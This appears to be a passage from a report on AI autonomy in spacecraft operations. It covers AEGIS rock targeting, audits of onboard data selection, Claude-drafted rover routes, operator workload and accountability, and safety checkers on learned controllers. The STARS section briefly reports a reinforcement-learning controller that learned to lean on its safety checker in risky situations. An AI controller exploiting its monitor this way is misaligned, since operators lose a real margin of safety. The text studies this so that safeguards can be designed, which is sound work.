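- Does each source apply to this spacecraft and its current configuration? Has a newer version replaced it?
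- Does the cited passage support the answer, including the numbers and units?
- Do the telemetry values in the answer match the archive, and how old are they?
- Is there definitely an anomaly, or has the assistant explained old or normal data?
- Does the answer identify the original fault, or only one of its effects? Can it account for all the affected equipment, and does it blame anything that is working normally?
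- What else could have caused the same readings, and which observation would tell the explanations apart?
- Is any important reading missing, and could the investigation itself have caused one of the symptoms?
- What would the proposed command do if the diagnosis were wrong, and could the team reverse it?
- Does the assistant have a record on similar faults that justifies its stated confidence? If not, the operator should disregard the number.

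If the spacecraft is in danger and there is no time for these checks, the operator should use the approved procedure for making it safe and continue the diagnosis afterwards.

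## Selecting science data and planning rover drives

In routine Mars rover operations, scientists choose which rocks to study and engineers plan how to reach them. Onboard software now makes some of the scientists' choices, and in December 2025 a language model on Earth drafted the routes for two drives. Route errors are more serious because they can end the mission, while a poor choice of rock wastes an observation.

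### From one day's images to the next day's commands

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who plan the work of NASA's rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. A strategic plan sets milestones for the next two to three months, and a long-term plan covers the next three to five sols (Martian days). The exact plan usually covers a single sol, and the team makes it in four steps:

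1. **Downlink.** The rover sends its latest images and data about its own condition.
2. **Science discussion.** Scientists propose observations and negotiate over which matter most.
3. **Engineering checks.** Engineers run simulations to find out which observations are feasible and how many will fit. They are also responsible for keeping the rover safe.
4. **Uplink.** Engineers translate the agreed plan into commands and send them.

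In a typical plan, the rover studies rocks the team has already seen, then drives, then makes more observations at the new location. But Francis and Estlin (2018) explain in *Automating Science on Mars* that pictures of the new location reach Earth only shortly before the next day's planning. Until then, the rover can photograph the sky or the whole landscape, but nobody can tell it which rock to measure.

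AI and other autonomous software save time at different points in this cycle:

| Tool | What it does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Chooses rocks to measure after a drive | What kind of rock to look for |
| On Board Planner | Adjusts the timing of activities during the sol | Which activities to include |
| AutoNav | Steers around obstacles | The destination and the route instructions |
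| Claude (two test drives) | Drafted the route on Earth | The destination and the final route |

On Board Planner is meant to reduce the idle time that the engineering checks create. Engineers cannot predict exactly how long an activity will take or how cold the rover will be, so they overestimate and add a margin, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2024), which manages both rovers. If they allow an hour for an activity that takes 40 minutes, a rover on a fixed timetable wastes 20 minutes. Perseverance switched to On Board Planner on 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the software has greatly reduced idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10%.

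In return, the team can no longer tell from its plan exactly when the rover did each task. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, argue that operators of such spacecraft need tools to reconstruct and explain decisions made on board, and to tell the spacecraft what they want. The second need may be harder to meet. Onboard software must be given the intentions behind a plan in advance, but Chan and colleagues found that these take shape gradually, over many conversations between scientists and engineers.

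### How AEGIS chooses a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets a rover gather science data in the hours after a drive. It has been in routine use on Curiosity since May 2016 and has worked on Perseverance since 2022. It mainly aims a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock so that a spectrometer can identify the elements in it.

Scientists first describe the rocks they want in terms that software can measure in a picture, such as size, shape and brightness. They can change this profile for every run. JPL and Francis and Estlin describe what happens next:

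1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera.
2. A program called Rockster finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines.
3. AEGIS measures the brightness, shape, size and distance of each outlined object.
4. It removes objects that are too small or too far away. It also excludes any target on or near the rover, which the laser could damage, and any too close to the Sun, whose light could damage the instrument.
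5. It ranks the remaining objects by how closely they match the scientists' profile.
6. It points the instrument at the best match, or the best few, and takes the measurement.

The process takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on the rover's slow processor. The ranking is only relative, so the top-ranked target may be a poor match if nothing better is in view. Appearance is also only a proxy for chemistry, which the scientists learn about after the laser fires.

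JPL gives these results for Curiosity:

| Period | What counts as a success | AEGIS | Blind targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | The preferred kind of target | Over 93% | About 24% |
| First four years | The preferred kind of target | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| First four years | Any rock or outcrop | Over 90% | Under 40% |

Blind targeting means firing the laser at a fixed angle without looking at what is there. Curiosity used to do this after drives, and it hit soil half the time, according to JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

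Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, say that a claim about software making scientific decisions needs a "meaningful baseline". Blind targeting is a fair baseline for deciding whether to use AEGIS, because the team had no better way to aim the laser in those hours, but it is a very easy one to beat when judging how good the choices are. A harder test would be to have scientists pick targets from the same pictures later, without seeing AEGIS's choices, and count how often they picked the same targets as AEGIS.

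AEGIS has also increased the amount of data Curiosity collects, with the rover's average rising from 255 laser shots per sol to 311 after the system was introduced. JPL calls this a 25% increase, though it works out to 22%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in operations may also have contributed.

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. One of Curiosity's targets had the highest concentration of chlorine its laser instrument had ever measured, and the science team followed it up. On Perseverance, measurements of AEGIS targets have helped the team decide whether to stay at a site. In one case, they showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for, so the rover moved on without collecting a sample. This saved time, but if AEGIS had picked unrepresentative rocks, the team might have left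 a good site without knowing it.

Another Perseverance instrument, PIXL, scans a rock with X-rays and adapts its data collection to the composition it measures. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this as the first decision of its kind by a spacecraft on another planet, to its authors' knowledge.

### When the sample is unlike anything in training

Interpreting a measurement is harder than choosing a target by its appearance. The Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer (MOMA), an instrument on Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, will look for organic molecules in Martian soil and rock. Its laser knocks molecules off a sample and gives them an electric charge. The instrument then sorts them by mass to produce a spectrum, a pattern of peaks that can take specialists a long time to interpret.

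According to *Science Autonomy and Space Science* (2022), the team may have as little as 24 hours to decide whether to test another spot, break selected molecules into fragments, analyse the sample another way or wait for a new one. Researchers at NASA therefore began developing machine-learning tools using spectra from a copy of the instrument on Earth, which had produced over 500,000 spectra from more than 300 samples. They had to remove spectra from calibrations and mechanical checks because these would have biased the results.

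The half a million spectra include about 1,700 per sample on average, so they are less varied than they sound. A fair test has to keep whole samples out of the training data, because a program could do well on a new spectrum of a familiar rock but badly on a new rock.

The tool suggests a general category for a sample and shows scientists the raw data beside it (NASA, 2023). Showing the raw data matters most when none of the categories is right. For example, a classifier might have only three categories, clay, sulfate and carbonate, and rate how well a spectrum fits each. For a real clay, the ratings might be 0.20, 0.008 and 0.002. Dividing the first by the total gives a 95% probability of clay. For a substance unlike all three, the ratings might be 0.0020, 0.00008 and 0.00002. The probability of clay is still 95%, even though the fit is 100 times worse.

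A tool for exploring Mars must therefore check the fit itself and report "unfamiliar" when it is poor, as a fault detector can abstain. One way to do this is to add a novelty detector. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (2021) applies one to images from Curiosity's Mastcam and notes that the method suits work where typical examples are plentiful and novel ones are rare.

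An unfamiliar spectrum may come from a dirty instrument, or it may be the discovery the mission was sent to make. The next step is to repeat the measurement, and then perhaps try an analysis that does not depend on recognising the molecule. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* proposes measuring a molecule's complexity by breaking it into smaller and smaller pieces until the instrument can no longer detect them.

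### Checking the data that nobody sees

If the MOMA tool gives a spectrum the wrong category, scientists can correct it, because the tool runs on Earth and they have the spectrum. The rover will send most of its data to Earth, but Lab Manager reports that later systems for the outer solar system will select which data to return.

Missions to moons such as Europa and Enceladus may have to let software choose which data to send. *Autonomous CE Mass‐Spectra Examination for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor* (Mauceri, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes software for an instrument that would look for signs of life there. The instrument could produce several orders of magnitude more data than the spacecraft could send, so the software summarises the observations and ranks them for transmission.

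Scientists can count how many of the returned spectra were useful, but once the spacecraft deletes the others, they can't tell how many good ones were lost. Everything they receive could be useful even if the software systematically deletes spectra from one important kind of sample. To detect this, they need the spacecraft to return some of the rejected spectra too, chosen at random.

For example, a spacecraft might record 10,000 spectra and have room to send 1,000. It sends the 900 that the software ranks highest, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 9,100. Scientists find 300 interesting spectra among the 900 and two among the 100. The calculation is then:

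- Estimated interesting spectra among the 9,100: 2% × 9,100 = 182
- Estimated share that the software ranked high enough: 300 / (300 + 182) = 62%

Without the random sample, the team would not have known that the software was missing over a third of the interesting spectra. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two finds. The 95% interval for the rate among rejected spectra runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the software may have caught anywhere from 32% to 93% of the interesting ones. Five such batches with the same results, giving ten finds among 500 random spectra, would narrow that range to 47% to 78%.

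The audit uses a tenth of the transmission capacity but reduces the scientific return by less than a tenth. If ten of the 100 spectra it displaced would have been interesting, the team loses those ten but gains two interesting ones from the random sample. The team should not label the random spectra when it gives them to scientists, who might otherwise look at them less carefully.

An audit like this can find common mistakes but will probably miss a unique one. If a single spectrum among the 9,100 contained evidence of life, it would have only a 1.1% chance of being in the random sample. Keeping the rejected data in memory until scientists have seen the audit would help more, because they could then ask for other spectra like the ones the software had missed. Short summaries of every spectrum would also give them something to search.

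### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

Rover drivers plan a route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, Perseverance's AutoNav software builds a three-dimensional map of the ground from camera images and picks a safe path (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). But AutoNav maps only the ground visible from the rover and cannot plan far ahead.

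JPL had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft the waypoints for two drives in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists the main inputs as high-resolution images from a Mars orbiter and maps of the terrain's slope. The model used these to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers gave the model information and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in a language made for Mars rovers.

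The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered over 500,000 variables. It tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software, predicted the rover's position along the route and checked for hazards. Even with so many variables describing the rover's behaviour, its ability to find hazards depended on how well the engineers knew the ground, because a simulation cannot detect a hazard that is missing from its terrain data.

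The engineers found the weakness in the draft using ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic describes the changes to the plans as minor, but sand is a serious hazard for a rover. NASA's Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may be true of the first draft, but it is misleading about the route sent to the rover, which drivers had reviewed and changed. The announcement also says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the ground-level pictures.

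Both drives succeeded, but they are very little evidence of how often such a route would fail. With no failures in two independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. The drives also tested the model, simulation, human review and AutoNav together, so they cannot show what would have happened if the team had sent Claude's draft unchanged. A better measure of the model's own reliability would be the share of its drafts in which reviewers found a dangerous mistake. The team could measure this safely by running the model in shadow mode.

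JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. The company that sells the model reported this estimate, which will hold only if reviewing a draft remains much quicker than planning a route from scratch. Reviewers who trust the drafts more may check them faster, but they will also be more likely to miss hazards such as sand.

Accounts published in August 2026 mention no later drives planned this way. Brown describes only the two December demonstrations, and Loupia writes in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026) that NASA is still testing the tool. By October, Perseverance had driven 28.1 miles (45 km), according to Caltech's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Breaks the Distance Record for Driving Off-World* (2026). The two AI-planned drives make up about 1% of that distance.

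### A lost observation and a damaged rover

The rover teams' existing division of work suggests who should answer for a mistake. Scientists choose the observations, so those who set the profile are accountable if AEGIS measures a dull rock because the profile was wrong. If the software overlooked a rock that matched the profile, its developers have to explain why. The loss is usually one measurement, which the team can sometimes make up the next day if the rover has not driven away.

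The engineers and the managers above them would be responsible for a damaged rover. In describing the December drives, neither JPL nor Anthropic says who would have been responsible if Perseverance had become stuck. But JPL's engineers reviewed the route, changed it and sent it, so they could hardly have blamed the model for a hazard visible in their own pictures. Anthropic might have had to explain how Claude made the mistake, but it did not decide to send the commands.

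The team would learn from the next telemetry that a rover was stuck, and an investigation would follow, but the team might never learn that it had lost an important observation. Someone can answer for a lost observation only if there is a record of what the software rejected. For AEGIS, JPL has published pictures in which rejected rocks have blue outlines and the best match is shaded green. Scientists still need to look at the rest of the picture, because a rock that Rockster failed to detect has no outline.

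Drivers have a similar record for the route. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a visualisation tool called Caspian, which shows the paths the rover considered from moment to moment and why it chose one over the others. The tool covers the rover's own choices between waypoints. To explain the waypoints themselves, the team would also need to keep the model's original draft, the data it was given and the changes people made.

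Some decisions belong to both groups. Choosing a rock is a scientific decision, but firing a laser at a rock beside the wheel could damage the rover. AEGIS therefore applies its safety checks whatever the scientists ask for, and JPL reports that none of AEGIS's actions on Perseverance has triggered the rover's own safety protections. Curiosity's team tested AEGIS on Mars for several months, gradually giving it more authority, before letting it fire the laser by itself.

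## Assigning decisions when analysis is faster than review

The engineers who reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance had two drives to check. Suppose instead that an operator's tool makes 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and each takes 12 minutes to review properly. One operator could review only 40 of them, so reviewing them all would take six operators.

A control centre that cannot find six operators has four options:

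| Response | What happens to the 240 recommendations | What the operator can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without checking | All go ahead after two minutes each at most | Very little, despite having approved all 240 |
| Review a sample | 40 get a full review and the other 200 go ahead | The 40, and reporting any problems they reveal |
| Delegate within bounds | Software carries out those inside preset limits, and the operator reviews the rest | The reviewed ones, and stepping in if the software misbehaves |
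| Slow the tool | The tool makes only 40 | All 40 |

In two minutes, an operator can read a recommendation but not check it against the telemetry or look for another explanation. The reliance experiments showed that people often follow wrong advice even when they look at the evidence.

Sampling is better for judging the tool than for stopping individual mistakes. If 12 of the 240 recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 40 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them, so the operator will probably learn that the tool makes errors. But on average, ten of the 12 will be among the 200 that nobody reviewed. Missing them may be acceptable if the team can reverse the resulting decisions later.

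Delegation works only if enough recommendations fall within the bounds. If 200 do, the operator has time to review the other 40. If only 150 do, the remaining 90 need 18 hours of review, and the operator is overloaded again.

Slowing the tool from 240 recommendations to 40 keeps the operator fully responsible, but the team may miss something important among the 200 it never sees. The loss is small if many of the recommendations were duplicates and the tool can merge all 240 into 40 separate problems. If engineers instead reduce the number by raising the alarm threshold, they are responsible for the faults that fall below it.

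### How responsibility moves upstream

With three shifts a day, the same tool makes about 263,000 recommendations a year. If a threshold decides which of them go ahead without review, the engineer who sets it has more influence over the spacecraft than any operator on shift. If the threshold lets everything through and 1% of the recommendations are harmful, the spacecraft will carry out about 2,600 harmful actions a year, so the choice of threshold needs far more than 12 minutes of review.

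Other people make similar choices earlier in the process. Whoever sets the software's bounds decides how much damage it can do before something stops it. The developers who choose the training data determine which conditions the software learns to handle, and whoever writes the list of permitted actions decides what it may attempt. A manager who assigns one operator to work that needs six is responsible for the lack of review.

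The operator still has duties, such as reporting odd behaviour and using the override when there is a clear reason to. But it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for a bad limit that someone else chose and the operator had no chance to check.

### The argument over a nominal approver

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a failure in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. If one of the 200 unreviewed recommendations damages a spacecraft, investigators will find the operator's approval in the log. The organisation can then truthfully report that a human approved the command, although the operator had no real chance to catch the mistake.

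The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* lists five conditions from a NATO working group that provide a useful test of whether an approver has real control. The person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do. The operator with 240 recommendations clearly lacks the time and probably lacks the understanding. The operator's freedom of choice may also be nominal if rejecting a recommendation means missing a deadline and having to explain why.

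One reply is that removing the approver's name could make things worse. A manager who must defend a decision in public has a strong reason to demand better tests, ask for more staff or refuse to use a tool. If nobody is named, the developer can blame the operator, the operator can blame the software, and the manager can blame both. The National Academies' chapter also notes that researchers widely agree a human should be in charge of a human-AI team. One reason is that people work better when they are more engaged in a task.

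The reply is convincing only if the named person can change how the work is done. Signing 240 approvals will not make the organisation more careful if the operator who signs them cannot reduce the workload or withdraw the tool. The manager who sets the bounds and the staffing can make such changes, so the manager should be named on the decision to delegate, and the operator only on the recommendations they had time to review.

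### Enforced limits in STARS

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed design for this kind of delegation. STARS was a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Its test case was a hypothetical mission in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it.

A neural network proposes each thrust or turn. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many simulated attempts and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward for good results. Before a command reaches the thrusters, a separate checker compares it with safety constraints. The paper counts 14 constraints and lists 11, which include avoiding collisions, slowing down on approach, keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, and staying within limits on temperature, battery charge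 and fuel.

For most constraints, engineers define a quantity *h* that is zero or more when the spacecraft is safe. For collisions, *h* could be the distance to the other satellite minus the smallest distance allowed. If *u* is the command and *u*₀ is the one the network proposed, the checker finds the *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*) for every constraint.

Here *α* is a function that rises with *h* and is zero at the limit. For example, if *α*(*h*) is 0.01*h* per second, a satellite with 100 metres to spare may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one with 10 metres to spare at up to 0.1 metres per second. A satellite at the limit may not get any closer. If the proposed command satisfies every constraint, the checker passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does. Some constraints, such as total fuel use, do not fit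 this form, so the checker switches to a backup controller when the spacecraft is about to break one of them.

The operator is on the loop and does not approve individual commands. Before or during the mission, the operator can choose between networks trained with different priorities, such as saving fuel or saving time. The operator can also change the value of each limit, rank the constraints by importance, switch some off, or override the network with scripted commands. Once the network is running, the operator has few ways to direct its individual actions and controls it mainly through the limits.

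This gives the operator more responsibility for some accidents and less for others. An operator who switches off the Sun constraint to get a better picture, and blinds an instrument, is responsible because they had the time and freedom to decide otherwise. An operator who left every limit at its approved value is much less responsible if the network finds a dangerous manoeuvre that none of the constraints prohibits. The engineers who chose the constraints then have to explain the gap.

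Training also affects how often the checker has to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues found that if a network trains with the checker running but is not penalized for triggering it, the network comes to rely on the checker in risky situations. The developers who set the reward are therefore partly responsible for how often the spacecraft gets close to its limits.

The team tested the network and checker in simulation and with drones that imitated the motion of satellites. On processors suitable for spacecraft, the network and most versions of the checker ran in less than 2 milliseconds, much too fast for a person to approve each command. The results are good evidence that software can enforce limits on a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues left studies of operators for later, so the results do not show whether operators would choose sensible limits, understand why the checker intervened,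 or notice when they needed to override it.

### Learned controllers in orbit

Developers have tested few learned controllers in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers on the subject and found three that reported tests in orbit, covering two demonstrations. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes another flight test, of a controller based on research from STARS. It attributes slow adoption to a "trust gap", in which nobody trusts these systems enough to do the extensive testing needed to trust them.

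One of the two demonstrations took place on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained entirely in simulation to turn the satellite with its reaction wheels. In its first test, on 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to within 1° of the target on every axis in 114 seconds. It issues a new set of commands every second, so an experiment of the maximum 15 minutes contains about 900 sets.

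InnoCube's team limited the risk with a monitoring program that runs separately from the network. If the satellite turns faster than 20° per second on any axis, or a wheel exceeds its permitted speed, the program switches the network off and stops sending commands to the wheels and other actuators. The wheels power down later, and an operator has to reset the system before another experiment. Stopping commands is safe on InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even when it tumbles. A satellite that must keep one panel facing the Sun would need a different fallback.

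The operators, who knew the spacecraft, also influenced how the network behaved through its training. The version that flew on 30 October had trained with no limit on how fast the satellite turned. The developers then trained it further, building in the operators' recommendation to stay below 10° per second on each axis, which left a margin before the shutdown limit.

According to Lu and colleagues, the retrained network met the 1° target in all seven trials of one manoeuvre, while the satellite's ordinary controller met it in three. The comparison favours the network, because InnoCube's original mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17° and its engineers had not tuned the ordinary controller for precision. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that the monitoring program never had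 to intervene in the experiments, so they did not show how well it would stop a misbehaving network in orbit.

A fallback did take over in the other demonstration, aboard the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, used a learned controller to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves with electric fans. They completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. On the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software switched to Astrobee's normal controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked while out of contact.

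This division of authority is sensible because the software had to respond to the position error immediately, while the decision to try again could wait for a person. But the operator made that decision without knowing what had gone wrong, and the researchers could not determine the cause from the data afterwards. They suspect the robot had misjudged its position. Trying again was reasonable for a small robot with a safe fallback, but would have been much harder to justify for a spacecraft approaching a crewed station.

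A 2026 test gave software authority over more of a satellite's work. In August, Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software had balanced imaging against battery charge, pointing and the spacecraft's health to generate 189 commands, which a satellite carried out over 24 hours. Another company's software approved the commands. A person taking 12 minutes per command would have needed about 38 hours to review them.

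The announcement gives little evidence of how well the checking worked. It omits how many commands the second program rejected and whether Hivemind used a learned controller for this work. Only one of the six satellites was real. A control centre considering such a system would need to see how the second program handled deliberately bad commands. Lu and colleagues rightly want reports of flight tests to state how much authority the software had and when operators intervened, because "autonomous" could describe any of these three experiments.

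### Giving authority to a distant crew

The signal delay to Mars can make ground approval impossible even if only one decision needs review. NASA's records show that urgent problems are common in crewed flight. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that the International Space Station has averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that required urgent diagnosis by mission control. The rate was three to four a year when the station was new. Ten of the 11 crewed Apollo missions had significant anomalies in which the crew relied heavily on experts on the ground. The station's average is higher than McTigue and colleagues' count of about one a year, probably because the two counts use different definitions.

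If a new Mars spacecraft had three to four such anomalies a year at random times, the chance of at least one during a seven-month journey would be 83% to 90%. Even at the station's long-term average, the chance would be 63%. A different spacecraft could be more or less reliable, but the crew should expect to face an urgent problem.

Diagnosis usually takes several rounds in which engineers suggest a cause, test it and reconsider. With a 40-minute round-trip signal delay, five rounds would take three hours and 20 minutes, not counting thinking time. Controllers also avoid sending commands when they do not know the spacecraft's present state, and their information about a spacecraft near Mars would always be several minutes old.

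A crew could follow a simple rule and wait for advice from the ground only if that would leave enough time for the repair. Suppose a leak will become dangerous in 90 minutes, the round trip for messages takes 40 minutes and the ground needs 30 minutes to work out an answer. That leaves 20 minutes, so the crew can wait if the repair takes 15 minutes but has to start without advice if it takes an hour. Mission planners can write such rules before launch so that nobody has to argue during an emergency about who is in charge.

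A Mars crew would need telemetry, training and spare parts as well as the authority to decide. Buckland and colleagues explain that the space station's crew usually cannot see the telemetry that mission control monitors, and that controllers often talk them through procedures step by step. If NASA gave a Mars crew the final decision without these resources, the crew would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures it had little power to prevent. The crew would be accountable for the choices it made with the resources it had, and NASA would be accountable for providing them.

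A Mars crew would also be more pressed for time than the operator with 240 recommendations. A handful of people would have to do much of the work that more than 80 experts do for the station, so they would need to leave a lot of monitoring to software. Buckland and colleagues expect AI to help with this but want the crew to make urgent diagnoses, with support from decision aids.

### Large fleets and the case for human decision

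The case for wider autonomy in large fleets starts with workload. If each satellite needs one 12-minute decision a week, a fleet of 100 needs 20 hours of review a week, and a fleet of 10,000 needs 2,000 hours, or 50 people working full time. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues that constellations will become harder for people to operate as they grow, and favours letting AI manage the fleet under human supervision. Halliwell is a partner at an investment firm, but The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google prototype AI-assisted monitoring of satellite constellations* (2026) also describes practical difficulties, with engineers switching between separate screens for telemetry, payloads and ground stations, and losing critical minutes during an anomaly while they compare the data by hand.

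Delay can also be dangerous, and Starlink already avoids collisions without a person approving each manoeuvre. A large fleet can tolerate the loss of one satellite more easily than a science mission can, and it makes enough routine decisions for operators to measure how often the software is wrong. This is a strong case for letting software take frequent, reversible actions without prior approval.

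Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* argues that rules that assume a human decision-maker do not apply when AI makes decisions in microseconds. People cannot approve each action at that speed, but they can still set the limits within which the AI acts. InnoCube's network chose new commands every second, but the operators decided how fast the satellite could turn and how long the experiment could last.

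The case for leaving decisions to humans is strongest when something unexpected happens. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of space travel and keep people safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, describes the alternative, in which AI does the heavy computation and human experts remain the "ultimate decision makers".

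AI is improving quickly, so its current limits may not remain a good reason to leave decisions to people. A more durable reason is that serious faults happen too rarely to show that software handles them reliably, however good it becomes. People's reliability is also unproven, but they can question an instruction that makes no sense, call in a specialist and explain their reasons afterwards. Software can increasingly do these things too, but a person still has to answer for the decision.

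The workload argument leaves out the risk that one bad limit in shared software could affect all of a large fleet's 10,000 satellites at once. Separate mistakes by 50 operators would probably affect different satellites at different times. The fleet's managers should therefore try a new limit on a few satellites first and make sure a person can stop it from spreading to the others.

### A sample authority table

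A control team can write these choices down before it needs them. This invented example is for an uncrewed science satellite in low orbit:

| Action | Who proposes it | Who checks it | Who approves it | Who can stop it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a spare heater | Onboard fault software | A separate onboard program, using power and temperature limits | The operations manager, in advance | The controller on duty, during a contact | The switch goes ahead, and an engineer reviews it at the next contact |
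| Move to avoid a collision | Planning software on the ground | Flight dynamics, after screening the new path for other encounters | The operations manager or a named deputy | Flight dynamics or the controller, until the last contact before the burn | The controller uploads the manoeuvre if it meets conditions the manager approved in advance; otherwise, the satellite stays on course |
| Loosen a safety limit | An engineer or an AI tool | A second engineer, using old telemetry and a simulator | The operations manager | Any member of the flight control team | The old limit stays in place |

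The last column matters most when the software analyzes data faster than people can review the results. Switching a heater can go ahead if no one responds, because it is easy to reverse and a cold component may not survive the wait. Changing a safety limit must not go ahead without approval, because it affects every later decision that depends on that limit.

Collision avoidance is harder because both moving and staying put can be dangerous. The manager might approve a manoeuvre in advance on the condition that the collision probability is still above the mission's threshold, the new path has passed screening and the burn uses less than a set amount of propellant. If the controller then uploads the manoeuvre without reaching the manager, the manager is accountable for the conditions and the controller for checking that they were met.

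The team should also count how many approvals the table assigns to each person per shift. If the operations manager has to approve more than 40 actions in a shift and each needs 12 minutes, some will not get a proper review. The team then has to name more deputies, delegate more of the reversible actions or have the software propose fewer actions.

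## Recording, investigating and answering for a decision

An authority table shows who may make a decision. After a failure, investigators also need to know what that person saw, how much time they had and what else they could have done. The team has to record these facts when it makes the decision, because memory is unreliable once people know the outcome.

### What a decision record contains

In the invented battery warning used earlier, the battery had reached 24 °C and the tool gave a 20% chance that a heater was stuck on. Suppose the operator requests a new reading and finds the heater drawing current although it should be off. The record might look like this:

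| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 3 December, 14:09 UTC: cut power to battery heater A |
| Data | Battery 24 °C at 14:01; heater current 0.8 A at 14:06; previous current reading six hours old |
| Model and threshold | Battery monitor 3.2, trained on data up to 31 October; warns when the chance of a fault exceeds 5% |
| Display at 14:02 | More sunlight 50%, sensor drift 20%, heater stuck on 20%, unknown 10%. Forecast for next contact: 27 °C (90% interval: 23 to 31 °C) |
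| Display at 14:07 | Heater stuck on 93% |
| Alternatives | Wait six hours for the next contact; cut power and also turn on the spare heater |
| Time available | Eight minutes from the new reading to the end of the contact |
| Operator's reason | "The current shows the heater is on. We can restore power later if this is wrong, and the battery won't get too cold before the next contact." |
| Authority | Controller on duty, under an approved procedure |
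| Command | Open heater A power relay; spacecraft confirmed at 14:10 |
| Result, added later | Current fell to zero; battery at 21 °C at the next contact |

The rise from 20% to 93% assumes that a healthy heater would give such a current reading 2% of the time. The team should store that assumption with the model so later readers can check it.

Software can fill in most of the fields, leaving the operator to write the reason and the alternatives. If this adds a minute to each 12-minute review, an operator who could review 40 recommendations in a shift can review only 36.

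The team has to save the text that was on the screen, because it may be impossible to recreate. A retrained detector can give the same data a different score, and a language model can answer the same question differently. The team should also keep the old model, so that investigators can test how it would have responded to other data. Later corrections should go in new, dated entries, so that nobody can rewrite the original reasoning in hindsight.

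Decisions to do nothing need records too. One of the most important decisions in the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter was to leave the spacecraft on its course. Software can log every warning that appears and whether anyone opens it, and the operator can add a reason when dismissing a serious one.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars on 23 September 1999 because of a units error. A program on the ground reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) also describes how the error went uncorrected for months although several people had seen signs of it.

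The thruster data files were unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of first using them in April, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the numbers. However, they could directly measure only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that. They also did not know that the spacecraft was calculating the same velocity changes in the correct units and sending them to Earth. The board thought comparing the two sets of figures early might have exposed the error.

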